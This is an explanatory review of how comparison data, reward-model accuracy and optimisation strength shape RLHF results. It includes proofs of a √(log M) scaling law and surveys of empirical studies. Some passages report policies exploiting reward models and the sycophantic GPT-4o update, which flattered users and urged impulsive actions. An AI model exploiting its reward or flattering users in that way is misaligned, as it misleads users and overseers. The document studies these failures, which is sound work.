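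The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in a passage updated for 2026, still describes a KL penalty as the regulariser in most RLHF implementations. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that training with the penalty still maximises the same faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies, and cites large training runs that succeeded without one. Those runs trained models to reason, and at least one used rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model. They show that a policy can safely move far from its starting point when the reward is reliable, but not that the penalty is unnecessary when the reward is learned from comparisons.

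## Experiments on how much more comparison data buys

How far developers can safely optimise against a reward model depends on its accuracy, which depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train it. Gao and colleagues varied M but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and test it with a gold reward model. Under their law, the largest achievable gain in true reward over the reference policy grows as √(log M), so each doubling of the data adds less than the one before.

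### A model of choosing among answers

The model replaces language with a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution. The formulas below measure rewards in standard deviations above the mean. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool admissible. Labellers compare M pairs, which the developer picks without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy ignores rewards, so its average reward is zero. The trained policy sees the labels and the prompt, then picks an answer, and it may diverge from the reference policy by at most D nats on average. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain is at most

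√(2 · min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from D follows from the inequality behind the PAC-Bayes bound. For any positive t,

t · gain ≤ D + ln(average of exp(t · reward) over the reference policy's answers).

The reference policy's answers have normally distributed rewards, so the average on the right is exp(t²/2). The gain is therefore at most D/t + t/2, which is smallest at t = √(2D), where it equals √(2D). Applying the same argument to normally distributed reward errors gives the earlier bound of e · √(2D).

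The limit from M starts with a count. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are admissible. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Let Z be the highest reward among the compared, admissible answers, or zero if none is above the mean. The gain cannot exceed the average of Z. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · reward) over those answers,

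average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, exp(t · average of Z) is at most the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most ln(1 + 2pM)/t + t/2. Choosing t to minimise this bound gives √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The limit in this second proof comes from the number of answers labellers looked at, so it would be the same even if they reported every reward exactly.

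To show that a policy can achieve a gain of this form, Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) answers and compare every pair of them once. Noiseless labels then reveal the complete ranking. The policy draws a random group of up to exp(D) admissible answers from this set and gives the highest-ranked one, which keeps its divergence within D. With Bradley–Terry labels, it ranks answers by the share of comparisons they won, and the loss from ranking mistakes vanishes as M grows. When D and p√M are both large, the gain is at least about

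√(2 · min{D, ln(p√(2M))}).

For a fixed p, the upper and lower limits eventually differ by a factor of at most √2. The gap is wider when p is small. With p = 0.01, M = 300,000 and unrestricted D, the upper limit is 4.2 and the lower limit is 2.0.

The two parts of the upper bound meet at D = ln(1 + 2pM), so Aouad and colleagues recommend that D grow as log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising D by 2.3 nats, the same increase as under the worst-case coverage bound.

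The model does not include the risk of overoptimisation, however. Its proxy is each answer's expected reward given the labels, so the score is correct on average whatever the policy does. The bound stays flat beyond the recommended D, and true reward would decline only if the reward model had systematic errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) get a worse outcome from a similar selection model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective provably tends to cause a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. They also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes, much as an intermediate D does in the experiments on overoptimisation.

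### The experimental test

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of questions people had asked chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter reference policy wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt for the gold model to label. The researchers raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

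They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and optimised against each proxy using best-of-N and exponential tilting. For best-of-N, they used N up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. Exponential tilting reweights the answers to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any optimisation strength, and they fitted a + b · f(M) to the results for ten values of M.

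The table shows R², the share of variation in peak gold reward that each choice of f explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

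The noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of them differed from the noiseless ones. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the fit is looser because averaging out noise takes more comparisons. They tried noisy labels only with the two smaller proxies.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. Paired tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but no test distinguished the two forms for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, and log M fitted its noisy-label results slightly better.

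R² can't distinguish between the candidate curves, because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If the peak reward followed log M exactly, a √(log M) curve fitted to ten such points would still have an R² of 0.998. That fit would also reach 0.998 if the true curve were a − b · M^(−0.1), which eventually levels off. The experiment therefore shows that gains slow roughly logarithmically up to 300,000 comparisons, but not whether they continue indefinitely. It is evidence against a curve that levels off as fast as a − b/√M, for which the R² would be only about 0.89.

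Under the fitted law, doubling the number of comparisons, M, from 300,000 to 600,000 would add about 9% of what the previous 500-fold increase added. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), the doubling would raise it by 2.7%, and raising it by 50% would take about two trillion comparisons in total.

### What grew along with the comparisons

Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so M = 600 means two prompts and M = 300,000 means 1,000. The curve may therefore show the value of more varied prompts, and 300 further pairs on an old prompt could help much less. Part of the early rise could also come from longer training, because each proxy trained for one pass in batches of 600 comparisons, which gave one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest.

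The recommended divergence budget remains largely untested. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not its position. With p close to 1 and M = 300,000, their rule would give a budget of about 13 nats, beyond the 8.0 nats that best-of-8,192 reaches. They also used the gold model to locate each peak, which a developer could not do.

The good fit does not confirm the mechanism in the proof either. Each training answer appeared in only one pair. In the selection model, the winner of a single noiseless comparison has an expected reward of 0.56, so no policy could gain more than that from such data, however large M is. The answers to the 128 test prompts appeared in no comparison, so the model predicts no gain on them. The proxies nevertheless picked out better answers to new prompts, so what they learned from some answers carried over to others. Aouad and colleagues treat p as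 a rough measure of this carry-over, but the model does not explain why it happens.

The gold rewards were not quite normal, either. They were skewed towards low values on all four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, which suggests fewer exceptionally good answers than a normal distribution would contain. If rewards have an upper limit, growth as √(log M) cannot continue indefinitely.

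### How the law fits with an error of 1/√M

The error that falls as 1/√M in the theory of reward learning and the gain that grows as √(log M) measure different quantities, so their rates are not directly comparable. The error is the loss against a fixed comparison policy, which can shrink to zero. The gain is measured over the reference policy and can keep growing as long as better answers exist, which is always the case in a large pool with normally distributed rewards.

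A single reward model can show both patterns. Suppose its error e is 0.1 standard deviations at M = 10,000 and falls as 1/√M. Let the comparison policy pick the truly best of N answers, so that its coverage coefficient C(μ) is N/√(2N − 1). A pessimistic method loses at most 2C(μ) · e against this policy, so its gain over the reference policy is at least the comparison policy's gain minus 2C(μ) · e. The table gives this lower bound for N = 100 and for the N that maximises it.

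| Comparisons, M | Guaranteed gain, N = 100 | Guaranteed gain, best N | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 2.06 | 2.11 | 200 |
| 1 million | 2.37 | 2.81 | 1,500 |
| 10 million | 2.46 | 3.41 | 12,000 |

With N fixed at 100, the guarantee approaches 2.51, the average reward of the best of 100 answers, and the shortfall shrinks as 1/√M. If N is instead chosen to maximise the guarantee at each M, the guarantee keeps growing, by 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 over successive tenfold increases in M, because a more accurate reward model can compete with a more selective comparison policy. The best N grows almost in proportion to M, and the highest of N normal rewards grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so the guarantee grows roughly as √(log M).

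The two theories also differ on answers that nobody has compared. The selection model leaves their quality unknown, whereas a linear reward model scores every answer using d weights determined by the comparisons. Once M is much larger than d and the comparisons cover every feature direction, further labels add little, and the gain depends on how strongly the developer optimises. Real reward models probably lie between these extremes. New prompts may keep introducing features that earlier ones did not test, which would produce slow but continuing gains like those in the experiment.

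### Which comparisons add most

If more data helps because it brings new features, new prompts should help more than further answers to old ones. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does RLHF Scale?* on mathematics, where the true reward is whether an answer is correct. In one series they used all 11,000 questions in their set and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set. For training sets of the same size, more questions gave better results than more solutions per question, and the difference was larger under best-of-64 than under best-of-4. The labels marked single solutions as right or wrong, so the finding may not carry over exactly to preferences.

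How much the two answers differ in quality also matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated uninformative pairs by having a gold model score ten answers to each prompt and keeping only the two ranked in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the gold reward. Comparing answers to different prompts helped substantially. A gold model can easily make such comparisons because it scores all answers on one scale, but a person might find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a piece of code.

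Much of a dataset may also be redundant. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selected the 10% of prompts for which the predicted preference varied most between pairs of answers. DPO on this tenth of a human-labelled dataset raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark, from 24.8% to 37.0%. With the full dataset, the win rate peaked at 36.5%, after about 64% of the data. The half-point difference is too small to show that the selected data were better, but the other 90% evidently added little. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) chose comparisons in rounds, retraining the reward model between them. Its selection methods worked better with small rounds, which let every choice draw on recent labels.

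### Collecting comparisons while the policy trains

The largest reported savings in data come from comparing the current policy's answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family and used a much larger reward model to simulate human choices. They collected one comparison for each of 200,000 training prompts. The offline method compared only the initial policy's answers, then fitted a reward model and trained the policy once. The online method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

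The best version of the online method also estimated its own uncertainty, using 100 small networks attached to the reward model. For each prompt, it generated 16 answers and selected for comparison the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. On one test prompt, about whether a comment was positive or negative, this rule selected the answers "positive" and "Neutral", while the opposite rule selected two ways of saying "positive".

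This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. The simulator served as the gold model, so the usual limits of such experiments apply. Asghari and colleagues developed all the methods by trial and error, and part of the difference could reflect how well they tuned each one. Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, so the reduction in comparisons depends on stable optimisation as well as on better data.

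They also extrapolate the offline curve to 5,000 times their largest dataset and predict that a million online comparisons would match a billion offline ones. Their formula for the win rate is 1 − 0.5(M/a)^(−b), where a and b are fitted constants, so the share of lost comparisons falls as a power of M. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and ignoring differences between prompts, this means the policy's lead in reward eventually grows as log M. If it grew as √(log M) instead, the losses would fall more slowly than any power of M. The predicted thousandfold reduction in comparisons therefore depends on whether the lead grows as log M or √(log M), which Aouad and colleagues could barely tell apart.

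Old comparisons are still useful once fresh answers are available. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a variant that kept the training set the same size in every round by sampling from all the rounds so far did much worse than pooling everything. Pessimism also still helps when there is more data. Coste and colleagues varied the size of the training set with a quarter of the labels flipped, and found that ensembles improved the final gold reward on top of the gain from more data.

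### From a better reward model to a better policy

Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and they name policy training and human preferences as next steps. Best-of-N and tilting only choose among answers that the reference policy already gives, whereas reinforcement learning can move the policy well beyond them. A better reward model may therefore help reinforcement learning less than best-of-N results suggest. Hou and colleagues found that PPO improved performance on reasoning tasks considerably less than best-of-N did with the same reward model. With four answers per prompt, PPO raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one overfitted noise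 in the preference data.

Raychev and colleagues compared two ways of training story judges on the same labelled data. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often at every model size. But in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The two groups also had different training objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause. If extra comparisons mainly improve a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set, developers can't assume that the trained policy will improve by as much.

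## Evidence from human preference data and deployed models

When people supply the labels, researchers have no gold reward model to score the trained policy. They use substitute measures, such as agreement with held-out human choices, scores on questions with known answers, or judgments by raters and language models.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters with the Bradley–Terry loss, using each pair only once.

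They chose StackExchange after training a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The StackExchange model agreed with 62.8% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two language models. The Quora model agreed with 60.2% and the Reddit model with 55.1%. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board reached 62.9%. Much of what it learned therefore carried over to other subjects.

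The team then measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources as the number of training pairs grew.

| Test sets | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: answers with planted errors, or polished but off topic | Power-law fall | Power-law fall | Power-law fall |
| Objective: mathematics, code, knowledge, exact instructions | No improvement | Weak fall on two sets, rise on some harder ones | Power-law fall on all six |
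| Subjective: choices by Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No fall | No fall | No fall |

The objective results fit the theory of misspecification, in which more comparisons help only if the model can represent the preferences they contain. The subjective losses either levelled off early or rose. Disagreement among labellers can explain the levelling off but not the rise, which means that the models' predicted probabilities moved away from the test labels. More votes probably brought the models closer to the preferences of StackExchange voters, which differ from those recorded in the subjective labels.

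Wang and colleagues traced part of the difference to style. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They ranked 82% of pairs correctly when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when voters had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and stayed level on the others, so the models depended less on length while some of the test labels still favoured it. After the team corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human labels. They leave open why more data still brought no improvement.

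The best amount of training data also depended on the benchmark. When the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 answers, its AlpacaEval score was highest after 600,000 training pairs, while its score on Arena Hard, another automated benchmark, kept improving up to 10 million. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but only Arena Hard includes an explicit request for concise answers.

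Forum votes were more useful for preparing a model to train on ordinary preference data. Training the 72-billion-parameter model on forum votes before 7,000 comparisons from one public dataset raised its agreement with Arena visitors from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gain was smaller, from 68.1% to 68.9%. Without forum votes, switching from the smaller dataset to the larger one added only 3.4 points for more than 100 times as many comparisons, although the datasets also differ in quality.

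Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models, one with forum training and one without. Forum training raised the policy's scores on five in-house benchmarks by 1.1 to 7.9 points. They modelled these benchmarks on Arena Hard, which is scored automatically, so the higher scores do not necessarily mean that people would prefer the policy's responses.

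### A scaling law for telling policies apart

Another way to deal with the shortage of human labels is to pre-train the reward model on a task that needs none. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with POLAR, the method introduced in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They collect answers from many language models, then show the reward model a prompt and two answers. The reward model learns to give a higher score when both answers come from the same language model than when they come from different ones.

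They trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the validation loss with two power laws:

loss = 0.9 × (parameters)^(−0.0425),

loss = 2.4 × (training compute)^(−0.0342).

Both fits have an R² of about 0.99, but the exponents are small. A tenfold increase in parameters reduces the loss by 9%, and a tenfold increase in compute reduces it by 8%. If the parameter law held indefinitely, halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters.

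This loss measures how well the reward model recognises which policy wrote an answer, and it could become very low without the model learning which answer people prefer. Human judgement enters only afterwards, when annotators rank three answers to each prompt and the researchers fine-tune the reward model on those rankings. The power laws contain no term for M, the number of human comparisons, so they cannot be used to test a law for preference data.

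Dou and colleagues found that pre-training the reward model improved the policies. They trained InternLM3-8B, an open model, against several 1.8-billion-parameter reward models and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks. The average rose from 56.5 before training to 57.6 with an ordinary reward model. It reached 59.5 when the reward model could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 62.6 when the reward model had also gone through POLAR pre-training. More than a quarter of the total improvement came from the reference answers, which ordinary reward models do not receive.

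Some of these differences barely showed up in tests on human preferences. The 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter POLAR models scored about the same on such tests, yet Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.7 when trained against the smaller one and 56.3 when trained against the larger one. The other three policies scored between 0.6 and 1.9 points higher when trained against the larger reward model.

### Returns from more prompts, rollouts and parameters

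Two industrial studies varied the scale of policy training itself. Hou and colleagues (2024), whose experiments on comparison data are described above, trained their reward models on a mixture of preferences and right-or-wrong labels. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. The table shows that some increases in scale achieved little.

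| Study | What increased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Prompts, from 1 million to about 6 million | Test score stayed at 37.7 |
| Hou and colleagues | Rollouts per prompt from 4 to 16, with a 9-billion-parameter reward model | Average score rose from 52.3 to 53.0 |
| Hou and colleagues | Rollouts per prompt from 4 to 16, with a 32-billion-parameter reward model | Average score rose from 53.5 to 53.6 |
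| Hou and colleagues | Reward model from 9 to 32 billion parameters, at 16 rollouts | Average score rose from 53.0 to 53.6 |
| Hou and colleagues | Policy from 9 to 200 billion parameters, with a fixed reward model | Gain from RLHF fell from 4.4% to 1.9% |

In a run over more than 200,000 prompts, Hou and colleagues saw the training reward rise steadily while scores on mathematics and coding improved quickly and then levelled off. They suspect that inaccurate reward models limit the gains. Larger policies gained less, which could also be because a stronger policy starts with fewer mistakes to correct.

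The result for extra prompts fits the theory. With a million prompts, the sampling bound in the worked best-of-N example would be about 0.006, far below the reward error. That bound does not strictly apply to a policy trained on the same prompts, but it suggests that error from sampling prompts was no longer the main problem.

Shen and colleagues looked for the cause in the rewards on the new prompts. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0.5 for a tie. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should have meant that the policy was beating its references. The team inspected the answers manually and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references, and that the highest-scoring ones exploited the reward model most severely. They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. Performance improved, but it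 fell again when they kept 20% or 50%.

They combined this selection with early training on mathematics and code. Human evaluators gave the resulting 150-billion-parameter policy an overall score of 67.6, compared with 64.4 for ordinary PPO on the original prompts (p = 0.01). Of the five skill areas, only the gain in science and mathematics was statistically significant.

Test scores also peaked during training, as in the experiments with simulated judges. In the run with all the new prompts, the overall score was highest at about step 3,500. Scores improved only until about step 2,100 on tasks that used a Bradley–Terry reward model or a reward model whose reference answers came from best-of-N. They improved until about step 2,800 on tasks with a correct reference answer, and throughout training on tasks that a program could check. The four kinds of reward applied to different tasks, so some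 of the difference may come from the tasks. Still, one would expect this order if less reliable rewards require earlier stopping.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, and compares the scores with the same models' results in two later uses. In one of these, best-of-16, the scores of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven other tests.

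The researchers used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B, an open model, against 17 reward models. The starting policy scored 54.1 on the tests used for PPO. Matched reward models in the table come from the same model family as the policy and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, normal training | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
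| Matched, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a different model, Llama | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The correlation between these benchmark and PPO scores is 0.72 over all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor models. For best-of-16 on the same reward models, the correlation is 0.91 with the poor models and 0.65 without them. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but among decent ones it gave the wrong order for PPO. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results with best-of-16, yet one of them raised the PPO policy only from 54.1 to 54.5. Each PPO figure comes from the best checkpoint found over several settings, so the table doesn't show any decline from training too long.

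Other studies also find that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts the results of reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and RLHF performance among the top reward models. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on the HelpSteer3 preference test had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policy, while a score that also checked the reward models' explanations of their judgments had a correlation of 0.95. However, accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its benchmark, which is built around individual users' preferences, matches both best-of-N and PPO performance much more closely.

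Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies against 13 reward models, with another reward model as the judge. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

They explain this partly by showing that some reward errors do no harm. If a reward model misranks two answers but scores both below the policy's current average, training generally makes neither more common. An error can even help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the true reward first makes the policy favour the mediocre answer, and progress can then stall for a very long time. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, training moves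 the policy directly towards the best one.

Shang and colleagues therefore proposed an accuracy measure that ignores misrankings in which every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak.

### What the coverage coefficient explains

A benchmark measures a reward model's errors on a fixed set of answers, while a policy's true performance depends on errors in the answers it learns to give. Best-of-16 keeps these two sets fairly close. Its coverage coefficient C, relative to the answers of the model that generates the candidates, is 2.9 whichever reward model is used. Under PPO, C depends on which answers the reward model trains the policy to give, and it can be far larger. A reward model with a lower average error can then produce a worse policy if it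 badly overrates a few answers that PPO finds. Low reward variance can also make accuracy a poor guide to policy performance, because it slows training.

The reward models trained on different prompts fit this account, since changing the prompts raises the prompt factor in C. The Llama-based models are harder to explain. One was trained on the same comparisons as two Tulu-based models, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. It scored higher on the benchmark (69.5, against 60.0 and 58.9), but its PPO policy scored lower (56.4, against 59.5 and 60.3). C depends only on the policy and the training data, so any given policy has the same C for all three reward models. The difference must come from the size of the reward models' errors, how closely those errors coincide with answers that became more common, or differences between the policies that training produced. C is therefore only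 part of the explanation, and *RewardBench 2* reports no measurements that would separate these causes.

Shang and colleagues' theory also qualifies the worst-case bound. Errors on very rare answers can dominate C · e, but Shang and colleagues prove that such errors barely affect gradient training for a limited time. For a policy with one prompt and linear features of length at most 1, let an error of size 1 affect a set of rare answers. The theorem guarantees that the trained policy differs by at most 0.01 in total variation from one trained on the true reward if the set's initial probability is below

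0.02 × exp(−10T),

where T is training time in the units of their continuous model, not a number of steps. At T = 1 this is about nine in ten million, and at T = 2 about four in 100 billion. The protection disappears quickly as training continues, which is when overoptimisation becomes a concern.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

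The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

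Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the other results.

An A/B test is a weak check on a reward built from user ratings because both record how users react at the time. If users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, this bias affects both the ratings and the test, and more ratings of the same kind would not reveal it.

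Because OpenAI made several changes at once, this case can't show which one caused the failure. The ratings may have rewarded agreeableness directly. Weakening the primary signal may have let training go further in a direction that signal used to penalise. Memory may have given the model more personal material to agree with, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need to train versions with one change each and compare them on the same sycophancy test. Its account doesn't include this comparison, the policy's divergence, or a curve of proxy reward against human judgement. The episode shows that a deployed model can pass offline and user tests and still fail in a way users notice within days, but it is not a measured example of overoptimisation.

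### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the coverage coefficient, C, for a deployed model. Hou and colleagues plotted KL divergence during training, but divergence only sets a minimum for C. C can't be inferred from a policy's quality either. Shen and colleagues found that RLHF did about as well as best-of-5 sampling, which draws five answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-5 has a C of only 1.7, but a PPO policy of equal quality may have moved much further from the starting model.

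A developer can in principle estimate C if known models wrote all of the reward model's training answers. This is much harder when the data include answers from people, as Wang and colleagues' forum data do, or from outside models whose probabilities the developer can't obtain.

Long answers make the problem worse because small changes in token probabilities multiply across the answer. Suppose the reference policy wrote the training answers, and a trained policy's answers are 500 tokens long with an average log-ratio of 0.05 nats per token. The divergence is then 25 nats, so C is at least exp(12.5), or about 270,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound C · e would be informative only if the reward error e were below about four in a million. Estimating C for a chat model might therefore show only that the worst-case bound is uninformative. A developer would learn more by asking people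 to judge a sample of the trained policy's answers and comparing their judgements with the reward model's scores.
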